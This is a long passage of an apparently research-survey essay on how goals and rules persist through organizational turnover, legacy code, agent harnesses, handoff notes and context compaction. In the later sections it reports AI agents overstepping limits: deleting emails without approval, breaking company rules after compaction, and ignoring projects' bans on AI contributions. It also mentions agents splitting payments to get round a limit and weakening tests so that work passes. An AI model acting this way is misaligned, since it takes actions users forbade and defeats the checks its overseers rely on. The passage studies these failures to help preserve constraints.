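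Two of the Authority's three original directors were still on the board when Selznick was there, so turnover at the top can't explain much of this change. No one had to rewrite the official doctrine either, because "grass roots" could mean every resident of the valley or the organizations that already represented its more prosperous farmers. The Authority's choice of partners largely determined which meaning applied. The librarian had the same problem with "serious purpose", but here some of the people interpreting the words had something to gain.

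### How the Forest Service kept its rangers in line

The US Forest Service faced a similar risk. About 800 rangers each ran a district, often far from any supervisor. They lived in small towns alongside ranchers and timber companies that wanted favours, and they depended on these people's goodwill. Herbert Kaufman visited five districts for *The Forest Ranger* (1960) and found that the rangers still carried out the Service's policies quite consistently.

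Kaufman attributed this to several practices that reinforced each other. The Service hired mostly graduates of forestry schools, who had learned similar methods and often already wanted this kind of life, and trained them further on the job. A large manual settled many decisions in advance, down to the forms a ranger should use. Rangers kept diaries of their working days and sent in regular reports, and inspectors visited to check the reports against what was happening in the forest. Members of the public who disliked a ranger's decision could appeal to a higher level, which gave headquarters another source of information.

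The Service also moved its rangers often. Transfers gave rangers wider experience and stopped them from becoming too attached to one community. A ranger who was hiding something also had to expect that a successor would find it. Frequent turnover in each post therefore helped to keep policy uniform, nearly the opposite of its effect in the case of the warhead material. This worked because the replacements came from inside the Service and had the same training. The Forest Service took care not to hire people with random beliefs, although such recruits benefited March's simulated organization.

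Common training may also explain why the manual worked as well as it did. The Service gave its written rules to people who already knew how to apply them. If rangers learned forestry from similar teachers, they would tend to read an ambiguous instruction the same way, and an inspector could correct those who did not. Kaufman's study can't separate the effects of the manual, the training and the inspections, because every ranger had all three.

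Kaufman saw a danger in this success, since people who think so much alike may be slow to notice that a policy needs changing. The case is also only weak evidence that the rangers had inherited the founders' goals, because, like the clerks in the strict retail stores, they were faithful to current policy, which their superiors could change.

### What striking cases can support

Researchers write about cases like these because something remarkable happened, so the cases are poor evidence of how often it happens. Suppose a government restarts 100 old production processes and three of them fail. The three failures lead to official inquiries and newspaper stories, while the 97 successes are recorded only in unpublished reports. A reader who knows only about the three failures can't tell whether the failure rate is 3 percent or 60 percent.

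A single case can still refute a general claim. The polio foundation disproves the idea that organizations change their goals only when they change their leaders. The lasers show that competent people with the published instructions can fail, though not that they usually do. Cases also reveal the steps in a process, such as the cleaning that removed an impurity, which researchers can then look for elsewhere.

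Explanations written after the event deserve more suspicion, because a clever enough author can make almost any outcome look inevitable. Sills's account is less open to this doubt because it appeared the year before the foundation announced its new programme. But it was one prediction about one organization, and O'Connor's determination to keep the foundation going may have mattered more than anything the volunteers believed.

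Kaufman's Forest Service may have resisted co-optation for reasons other than its transfers and inspections. Like Selznick's Tennessee Valley Authority, it was a federal agency that dealt with land and powerful local interests. But it was nearly thirty years older, its rangers shared a profession, and it did not depend on its allies for survival as the young Authority did. Any of these differences might explain why the two agencies turned out differently. A better test would choose a set of agencies before anyone knew how they would turn out, record how each one hired, trained and moved its staff, and check twenty years later which had kept their original purposes.

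## Software that outlasts its authors

The Forest Service needed inspectors because a ranger could ignore the manual. A computer program applies its rules every time it runs, so it can preserve its authors' decisions exactly even when nobody remembers the reasons for them.

Imagine a wholesaler whose customers mostly paid by cheque in 2003. After several large cheques bounced, the finance director asked for a safeguard, and a programmer added a line to the order system that holds any order over £5,000 for two days, long enough for a cheque to clear. By 2026 every customer pays by instant bank transfer, and the director and the programmer have both left, but the system still holds the orders. Sales staff tell customers that large orders take two days to process, and new clerks learn this as a fact about large orders.

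The people who wrote the rule wanted to avoid shipping goods before payment was certain. The software still applies the delay exactly as written, but the delay no longer serves that goal. If the firm began accepting a payment method that customers could reverse after a week, the same line of code would release the goods too early.

A new programmer could delete the line in seconds but might not know what else depends on it. Perhaps the warehouse now uses the two days to fetch bulky stock from another depot. The delay would then have a use its authors never intended, like the old cleaning process in the warhead programme. A comment in the code, such as "wait for cheque to clear", would have helped. But computers ignore comments, so a comment can become wrong without causing a fault that alerts anyone.

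### Programs that resemble their makers' organization

Some features of a program have no technical reason that a successor could discover. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organizations are "constrained to produce designs which are copies" of their own communication structures. If two parts of a system must work together, the groups designing them have to communicate to agree on how the parts will connect. A diagram of the parts and their connections will therefore match a diagram of the groups and their contacts, except that several parts designed by one group correspond to a single point in the diagram of groups.

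Conway gives the example of a research contractor that had eight people to write compilers for two programming languages, COBOL and ALGOL. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Managers assigned five people to the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three to the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. However, the managers had first estimated each job's difficulty, so the harder job may have needed both more people and more phases.

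In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether people's contacts with each other match the technical connections in their work. Among descriptive studies of firms and industries, 70 percent strongly supported the hypothesis, 22 percent partly supported it and 8 percent did not support it. But 56 percent of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, did not support it. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that digital tools let people coordinate without the contacts they would need in a firm.

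In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (2012), MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak compared programs that did the same job but came from different kinds of organization. Some came from open-source projects, in which scattered volunteers work on code that anyone may read and modify, and the others from small, dedicated teams, mostly in companies. For each program they calculated the *propagation cost*, the average share of source files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files.

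Their example has six files. File A uses B and C, B uses D, C uses E, and E uses F. A change to F could affect E, C and A as well as F. Counting this way for all six files gives 15 effects out of a possible 36, a propagation cost of 42 percent.

| Type of program | Open-source project | Dedicated team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial management | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
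| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

The loosely organized projects produced programs with more independent parts in every comparison, as Conway would have predicted. But MacCormack and colleagues included only large, successful open-source projects. Volunteers may avoid programs where every change disturbs everything else, so open-source projects with tangled code may have failed before the study could include them.

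If Conway is right, successors can mistake an accident of staffing for a design decision. A programmer who inherited the COBOL compiler might look for a technical reason for its five phases, when it had five because five people had been available.

### The theory in the programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, and that code and documents are secondary. Naur called this understanding a *theory*, in Gilbert Ryle's sense of being able to do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. When asked for a change, they can see how it resembles what the program already does. The wholesaler's original programmer, for example, could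 have said at once that instant transfers needed no delay.

Naur's main example is a compiler written by one group, A, which another group, B, wanted to adapt for a slightly larger language on another computer. Group A gave group B the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group A immediately saw that several of group B's major proposals for adding the new features ignored facilities the documents had discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. It suggested simple alternatives, and group B got the compiler it wanted.

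The lasting damage came later, when other programmers in group B's organization took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that miscellaneous additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if computers kept running it. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, and usually preferred to let a new team discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

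The compiler case shows that a motivated team can have good documents and still miss the point of a design. It does not show that rebuilding the theory is impossible, because nobody tested whether group B could have done so with more time. The people who designed the compiler also judged the damage themselves, and users may have been glad of the additions.

### Projects that lose all their core developers

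Open-source projects offer a larger test, because their public records show who changed which file and when. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They estimated each project's *truck factor*, the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble, by finding the smallest group who were the main contributors to at least half the files. The truck factor was one in 57 percent of the projects and two in another 25 percent.

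Developers counted as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By this measure, 315 projects, or 16 percent, had lost all their core developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41 percent) survived, meaning they gained at least one new core developer. In 41 percent of the survivors, none of the new core developers had contributed before the old core was gone.

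In about fifty projects, then, newcomers took over a program that Naur would have called dead. But they may not have worked from the code alone, since departed developers can still answer questions. When Avelino and colleagues asked new core developers what had helped them, 12 of the 29 who answered mentioned friendly and active owners or members, and only two mentioned clean, well-designed code.

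The survey also suggests that users can preserve a program's purpose after its developers leave, even if no user understands its design. Seventeen of the new core developers, just over half of those who gave a reason, had stepped in because they were using the program themselves. They already knew what it was for and needed it to keep working.

Survival here means only that someone new is doing much of the work. Naur's compiler would have counted as surviving throughout the ten years its design was decaying.

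Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many smaller ones. About 90 percent had lost all their core developers at least once, and 27 percent of those survived. Smaller projects are probably more fragile, but the two studies also counted losses differently. Avelino and colleagues measured absence against the project's latest change, so a project where everyone stopped at once did not count as a loss. Nourry and colleagues counted developers as gone after a year without contributions, which would include projects that had ended. Survivors tended to be younger than other projects in the first study and older in the second.

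### Counting abandoned files

Large projects rarely lose everyone, but they can lose the only people who understood particular files. Rigby, Zhou and colleagues studied the Chrome web browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*. They called a file abandoned once people who had left were the last to edit at least 90 percent of its lines. The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files this way per quarter, and they estimated an average of 797 for the worst 5 percent of quarters. The second figure is shaky because they had only eight quarters of Avaya data and extrapolated from a fitted curve.

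Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, found the same pattern of mostly small losses and occasional very large ones in eight open-source projects. In seven of them, at least a quarter of abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more, and in five, more than half did. A rule like the wholesaler's two-day hold could easily survive in such a file, though many of these files may have needed no attention because they still worked.

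Last edits are a crude measure of understanding. A colleague who has studied a 100-line file for weeks without changing it does not count as knowing it, while someone who only adjusts the spacing on eleven lines can stop it from counting as abandoned. Even so, the records show who usually takes over abandoned files. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, Wilson's (2021) review of research by Rigby and colleagues, reports that 81 percent of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience there, compared with 54 percent at Chrome. In ordinary turnover, then, abandoned code often passes to people who have worked alongside its authors, as Naur recommended.

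### Recovering the code without the reasons

AI systems have made it much easier to recover a program's source code. Compiling a program normally discards the comments and many of the names that explained the code to human readers. *Decompilation* works backwards from the compiled program to readable source code. Hobbyists have long decompiled old video games to study them or run them on new machines. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that AI now easily does this work, which used to be "brutally difficult".

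Koebler reported that a community devoted to such projects had shut down. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the complaint that AI had "broken the community aspect" and mentions people who misused the published code. *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some other groups have also given up. The polio foundation found a new purpose when a vaccine achieved its first, but these hobbyists had apparently valued working on the problem together as well as solving it.

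An AI system can check its reconstruction of a program by compiling it and comparing the result with the original, but it cannot confirm the reasons for the code this way. It could work out from the wholesaler's finished program that orders over £5,000 are held for two days. But a programmer worried about cheques, stolen cards or a slow warehouse could have written the same rule, and all three versions would compile to the same instructions.

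Other evidence might settle the matter, such as an unused option in the program for paying by cheque, or an old email containing the finance director's request. AI systems can search such material quickly, so they may recover many reasons that no employee would have had time to look for. If no evidence survives, they can offer a plausible explanation that may be wrong. For example, someone who asked why the COBOL compiler had five phases could get a convincing technical answer even if the real reason was not technical.

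codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, replies to Naur that a program does pass on part of its theory, as traces in the code. On this view, language models follow the traces extremely well but lack the theory, and so tend to extend programs in odd ways. Naur also thought that only people could have a theory. But Naur's own criteria concern what someone can do. A model that could explain and justify each part of a program, and add features that fit its design, would meet them. Researchers could test this by giving a model group B's task and asking the original authors to review its proposals.

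### The program around the model

A *harness* is the program that turns a language model into an agent. It runs the model repeatedly, gives it tools, manages its context and memory, and controls which actions the model may take. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, nearly all for agents that write software. Operators can keep a harness when they replace the model, so decisions written into its code can still apply to the next model.

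But every rule in a harness leaves something to the model's judgement, as these invented examples show.

| The code enforces | The model decides |
|---|---|
| No single payment over £1,000 | Whether to split a £3,000 bill into three payments |
| No changes outside the project folder | Which files in the folder people still need |
| The agent cannot finish until the tests pass | Whether to repair the program or weaken the tests |
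| A summary whenever the context is nearly full | What to leave out of the summary |

Suppose the payment limit exists so that a person approves large expenses. One model might treat three payments of £1,000 as a way round the limit and request approval, while its replacement might send them. A programmer can cap the daily total, but that rule also covers only the cases the programmer thought of.

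Harnesses differ greatly in how much they enforce. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has fixed rules, a sandbox that restricts what the agent's commands can reach, and a language model that reviews requests for approval. The rules and the sandbox work the same way after any model is replaced, but the reviewer's decisions could change if OpenAI replaced the reviewing model, even with the same instructions.

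Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the harnesses with their versions from three months earlier and found that developers were moving policies out of the prompt and into configuration settings. This should make the policies more durable where the harness applies the settings itself. Instruction files that agents read at the start of a session work only as far as the model follows them.

Harness code can also carry know-how between models. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that automatically improves a harness for coding tasks. The improved harness also helped models from other families. The gains came from tools, long-term memory and the code connecting the parts, not from the system prompt alone. But the benchmark gave every model its goal with each task, so the result does not show that a harness can preserve a goal.

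Harness code stays fixed only if the agent cannot change it. Some agents now write their own *skills*, reusable instructions that can include code, and an agent with wider permissions could edit its tools too. It would then face the same problem as the wholesaler's new programmer. It might delete a pointless delay, but it could also remove a payment limit because nobody had recorded what the limit was for.

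## Experiments on instructions and notes passed between AI agents

When the harness leaves a decision to the model, the model has to receive the goal as text, such as a system prompt, an instruction file in the project folder, a summary of earlier work, or a note from the previous agent. In 2026, several research groups measured how much of this text survives and whether the agents that receive it act on it.

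### A chain of eight agents

Handoffs of unfinished work are hard to study because on a real task nobody knows exactly what the departing agent had understood. To avoid this problem, Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games, or "worlds", with hidden rules. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps display the settings the dials must have. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move first. An agent that takes too long loses the game. The agent has to work all this out by playing, and a row of five marks shows its progress.

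Each round of play, which Liu calls a life, starts from a different layout, so a successor needs the rules and gains nothing by repeating its predecessor's moves. Liu could write down each world's rules in 300 characters or fewer. Agents that received this text averaged at least 4.6 marks out of 5 with each of the six models, while agents that received nothing averaged between 1.1 and 2.2.

Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents on the same model, each of which played one life and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. For every model, the chain learned more slowly than the single agent. By its eighth life, it did about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life or earlier. The notes failed to pass on between 19 and 48 percent of what a model gained from its history. In an earlier experiment with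 video games, by contrast, chains of people had roughly kept pace with individuals.

### Where the loss arises

The chain differs from the single agent in who plays, how much text is passed on, and how often that text has been rewritten. Liu separated these effects with two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives. In the other, it received only a 300-character note, but its writer could read the complete record first. The table gives the results for the model gpt-6.1-sol on the ten worlds where its loss was greatest.

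| What the agent starts each life with | Average marks, lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| R: a note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| C: a note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| F: the full record | 4.29 |
| M: its own history of every earlier life | 4.24 |

The total loss, M − R, then splits exactly into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

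A fresh agent with the full record did as well as the one that had played every life, so replacing the agent did not itself lower the score. Compressing the record into a note once lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Compressing repeatedly, so that each note was partly a summary of an earlier note, lowered it by another 1.82. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70 percent of this combined loss. It recovered 82 percent for gpt-6-astra but only 40 percent for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, which summarized badly even when it had the full record.

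Liu picked these worlds for their large losses, so bad luck in the original chains probably inflates the figures a little. On all 56 worlds, gpt-6.1-sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or 61 percent.

Most of the loss occurred because the writers hadn't worked out the rules yet. Lack of space can't explain most of it, since the rules fitted into 300 characters. Suppose an agent turns a dial and sees a lamp change from dim to bright, but leaves this out of the note because it means little by itself. Three lives later, another agent sees the same lamp blinking. The two observations together would reveal the rule, but the first is lost. The early laser builders left the short wire out of their articles for much the same reason. Telling the writer to revise the old note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed and ruled out, barely helped. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the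 score to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations that no one could explain yet.

Rules that did get into a note usually carried over to the next one. When one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes had a rule right, the next note also had it right 89 percent of the time. At that rate, though, only 44 percent (0.89^7) of the correct rules in the first note would stay correct through all seven rewrites. When a note had a rule wrong, the next note repeated the error in 60 percent of cases and corrected it in 16 percent. Liu relied on another model to grade the notes, but the scores of the agents that played from them are consistent with its grades.

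These findings all concern know-how. The row of marks on the screen gave every new agent something to aim for, so the notes did not have to pass on the goal of scoring. Similarly, the experimenters in the dark room told each newcomer to judge the light. The worlds are also tiny, and Liu does not expect the loss to be the same size in real work.

Agents that work at the same time can also fail to pass on information. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that told a second agent to fetch economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's policy barred bots, but the second agent didn't report this, so the first kept sending it back to the site.

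### What compaction does to instructions

The summaries written during context compaction can lose the user's instructions as well as the agent's discoveries. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied *side constraints*, which are instructions about how an agent should do a task, such as "Show me the draft before sending anything."

Researchers asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost the instruction (37 percent).

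Repeating the constraint right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues show, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may be why a reminder wasn't always enough.

A larger test used 15 different constraints, placed at the start of long histories of chat, tool use and web research. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the summaries were a few hundred. On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived. That average includes two mechanical methods, such as keeping only the last five turns, that preserved almost none of the constraints. The language models alone kept about 23 percent.

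Results also varied widely around the average. With the same summarizing prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98 percent of the constraints in research histories and 7 percent in chats. Wang and colleagues had made the chats by joining a hundred or more separate conversations, so a summarizer could easily assume that an instruction at the very beginning no longer applied. But the methods also lost most of the constraints that people had actually written, keeping at most 29 percent of 126 taken from software issue reports. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and a human who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with all of them.

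A simple remedy was to have a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting constraint onto a separate list, which the system attached to the summary. The list kept between 90 and 95 percent of the constraints. When Wang and colleagues offered a model two possible actions, it chose the permitted one 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list, compared with about 54 percent with the summary alone.

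Some of that gain had nothing to do with compaction, because a list at the end of the context works partly as a reminder. Even when the full history still contained the constraint, tens of thousands of words back, the model chose the permitted action only 59 to 71 percent of the time, little better than guessing. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of long conversations, likewise found that models follow even a single instruction less well as the conversation grows.

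### The system prompt as a carrier

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents company rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the firm, and later asked them to do something that would break one. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was visible, but after compaction they broke it 30 percent of the time.

Chen put the same five rules in different parts of the context and tested three models. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, by 45 when it was an entry from memory and by 33 when it arrived in the output of a tool. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt. The harness copied the system prompt into the new context word for word and summarized only the rest, so much of a system prompt's durability comes from ordinary code.

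Whether agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. Agents running on GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs when they worked from GLM's own summaries and in 53 percent when they worked from DeepSeek's. An operator who tests only the acting model could easily miss this effect.

Compaction also raised violations of company rules by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general norms, such as not destroying a live database. Training had already made most models reluctant to break the norms, so they didn't have to be in the summaries. Trained dispositions can therefore preserve goals too, and compaction can't erase them, but the developer chose what they contain. The rules an organization adds itself are the most likely to be lost.

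### Losing a rule and breaking it

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on long jobs. In one job, the agent had to rebuild a program given only the finished version and its documentation. Three rules forbade copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original.

The first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Agents wrote later summaries from earlier ones, and nothing restored a lost rule. Although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules on average, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. One model's result is therefore a poor predictor of another's. Claude Sonnet 5 counted the missing rules. When a human checked its counts, most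 disagreements were over rules it had wrongly counted as kept, so the real losses were probably slightly larger.

Salle and colleagues then checked whether agents broke the rules that their summaries had dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, but in 10 of them it did so before the first summary, so compaction was mostly not the cause. Among runs with no violations before the first summary, agents broke a dropped rule in 0.6 percent of the intervals between compactions and a surviving rule in 0.3 percent. In real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again and 26 of the 137 surviving ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

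This is much weaker than what Chen found and what Wang and colleagues found, and test design probably explains most of the difference. Chen followed every compaction with a request that invited a violation, and the inbox agent received a prompt to continue. In ordinary work the forbidden action may never come up, and half the dropped constraints in the real sessions never did. Losing a rule does harm when the work leads toward the action it forbade and the model has no other reason to avoid it. It is still unclear how often that happens in practice.

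### Instruction files in code repositories

Operators can protect instructions from this kind of loss by keeping them in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Many software projects now have one, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with an overview of the code and rules for working on it.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents, using four pairings of agent and model on 138 new programming tasks and 300 from an established benchmark. The agents took notice of the files. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, and files written by models lowered it very slightly.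 Costs rose by about a fifth because the agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, later ran a controlled comparison with two agents, 17 tasks and 288 scored runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53 percent of runs without a context file and 56 percent with one, while Codex succeeded in 59 percent without one and 57 percent with one. The study was so small that it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement, so these figures add little by themselves. More usefully, Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had failed through faulty design or careless wiring, which no fact in the file would have prevented.

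In one project, the file did change how an agent worked. It included a warning that the full set of tests took more than twenty minutes, and Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7. Its success rate stayed about the same, so measuring only success would have missed the change.

Studies disagree on whether instruction files help agents succeed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which reviews such studies, mentions one in which the files did help. It also cites an experiment by Xu and Wu, in which Claude Code and Codex followed an out-of-date file in about 90 percent of their choices. Like the wholesaler's two-day delay, this is a case of high fidelity to the wrong thing.

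Agents also don't follow every instruction. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote small programs to check individual instructions against 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 real projects. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never, so a project's owner can't assume any particular instruction will work.

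### The objective and its limits

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people steered a coding agent, and found 269 constraints that were still in force at compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of them. They omitted 6 percent of the statements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. A second judging model was stricter overall, but its results showed the same broad pattern.

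If a summary omits the user's objective, an agent can still infer it from the work already done. For example, a half-built search page in the project folder shows that the user wanted a search page. An instruction such as "Don't touch the payment code" can't be recovered this way, because the code looks the same whether someone has forbidden changes or nobody has made any yet. An agent can therefore lose track of a restriction and still continue the job. For two of the models, scores on the long tasks hardly changed however early Salle and colleagues triggered compaction, even as the rules disappeared from the summaries.

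Agents can ignore a limit even when they receive it in full. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects' rules about contributions from AI. The agents sometimes obeyed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code. In the basic runs, they never obeyed a rule that required them to give up the job, either by refusing it or by handing it to a person. This was partly because they rarely read the rules, opening the policy file only 12 times in 347 runs. But even when the ban on AI contributions was quoted to them directly, only one of the four refused, in 10 percent of its runs, and none ever handed the job to a person.

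The evidence therefore supports distinguishing an objective from the limits on how to pursue it, because a successor can inherit the objective almost perfectly and lose nearly all of the limits. The two are not always easy to separate. Someone who asks for suggested deletions wants a tidy inbox but also wants to decide what goes, so an agent that deletes emails without approval has missed part of the goal. The experiments were also an easy test for objectives, because the agents could usually recover the task from their files or from the next message. None of them shows how well an objective would survive if it were passed on only through a chain of summaries.

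Operators can at least keep the limits in the system prompt, on a separate list or in code, rather than rely on the summary to preserve them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes ContextCov, which turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks outside the model. Agents followed the rules 88 percent of the time with these checks in place and 67 percent of the time when the rules were only in the prompt. But such checks, like the cap on payments, cover only the cases that someone anticipated.

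## Experiments that replace the model and keep the files

Operators who put a goal in a system prompt or a memory store usually expect it to survive a change of model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, defines an agent as its identity, memory and code, and treats the language model as a replaceable part, like the server the agent runs on. Researchers can test whether the goal survives by changing the model and leaving everything else alone.

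### One persona, three models

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different developers the same two texts, a persona and a memory. The persona described a "compliance-aware enterprise assistant" that treats rules as non-negotiable. The memory recorded three occasions when the assistant had refused to cut corners. In week 3, for example, it had declined a manager's request to skip a verification step.

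Each run began with a general question about how the agent would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The agent then chose among several actions in a workplace dilemma, which sometimes included an urgent deadline, an insistent manager or an argument that the rule did not apply. Another message then challenged its decision. A separate model judged the answers.

In all 5,760 runs, the agent's opening answer scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for commitment to the rules. The agents' later behavior varied more. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent still complied after the challenge. The middle-column figures for GLM and DeepSeek are calculated from the published differences.

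| Model | Without the persona and memory | With the persona and memory |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| Gemma4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |

The two texts raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and had no significant effect on the other models. With the texts in place, Gemma's compliance was 3.3 points higher than GLM's and 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek's. Both gaps were larger than the variation between repeat runs of one model, which was under a point. GLM and DeepSeek differed by 0.7 points, so an operator could have swapped one for the other without a detectable change.

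These differences are small, although GLM broke policy about twice as often as Gemma. Kang and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. Judging by their published intervals, a standard correction for three pairings would leave both gaps between models borderline significant at best, while Gemma's 5.8-point gain would remain clearly significant. All the runs came from 12 basic scenarios, each in eight variations, so a different set of scenarios might have given a different ranking.

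The table also shows that the shared texts did not make the models more alike. Compliance varied between models by 2.8 points without the texts, with Gemma last, and by 3.3 points with them, with Gemma first. An operator who replaced GLM with Gemma would have seen compliance change in either case, but in opposite directions. Adding a note that the agent's infrastructure had been updated but its identity and values had not changed made no significant difference to any model.

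The rules stayed in the system prompt throughout, so the persona and memory could only reinforce them. Both were also short texts that the researchers had written, whereas a working agent's memory usually contains its predecessor's work, which can influence a new model in ways nobody intended.

### Habits in the predecessor's record

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied jobs that last several sessions. In one, an agent buys six compatible products on a shared budget, one per session. It starts each session with the full record of the earlier ones, including its reasoning, searches and findings. At a set point, a different model takes over and inherits the record.

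The new model tends to pick up the old one's habits, which Choi and colleagues call *behaviour transfer*. To measure it, they take a habit such as the number of words in a search query. Let v(X) be the old model's average and v(Y) the new model's average, each when working from its own record. Let v(X→Y) be the new model's average after it inherits the old model's record. The shift is

[v(X→Y) − v(Y)] / [v(X) − v(Y)].

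A shift of 0 means the new model kept its own habit, and a shift of 1 means it fully adopted its predecessor's. A negative shift means it moved further away from its predecessor's habit.

The small model Qwen3.5-4B normally wrote queries of 3.82 words, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B wrote queries of 8.18 words. When the small model took over from the large one, its average rose to about 7.92 words, so the shift was

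(7.92 − 3.82) / (8.18 − 3.82) = 0.94.

The large model changed almost as much when it inherited the small model's record. The table converts the published shifts back into words per query.

| Record the model works from | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.8 | 8.2 |
| The other model's, in full | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| The other model's, without the reasoning | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Summaries of the other model's sessions | 3.1 | 6.2 |

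When each model inherited the other's full record, the two nearly exchanged habits. Mentions of checking work also became less frequent in the large model and more frequent in the small one.

A summary weakens this effect because it removes the examples. It might record that the agent bought a certain camera and has $120 left, but omit the three detailed searches and the two cameras it rejected. The successor learns the current state of the job but much less about how its predecessor worked. However, the summaries also removed the examples a model would have had in its own record, so some of the change in the last row may be unrelated to the predecessor.

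Losing those examples can help or hurt, depending on which model wrote them. When the large model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7 percent of the remaining tasks with the full record and 29.9 percent with summaries. When the small model took over from the large one, its success rate fell from 28.6 percent with the full record to 14.7 percent with summaries. The small model may have lost a good example to follow, or facts it needed, since the deleted reasoning contained intermediate results and budget checks. Choi and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They propose summarizing only the weaker model's sessions, and only when a stronger model takes over. In tests where two models alternated, this usually worked better than passing on the full record.

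The predecessor's mistakes only partly explain why inherited records matter. Among pairs of records with the same successes and failures, taking over from a stronger model still generally helped, and taking over from a weaker one generally hurt. In one exception, DeepSeek solved more physics problems after inheriting the record of the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B. It reached its length limit before finishing an answer in 6 percent of sessions instead of 15 percent.

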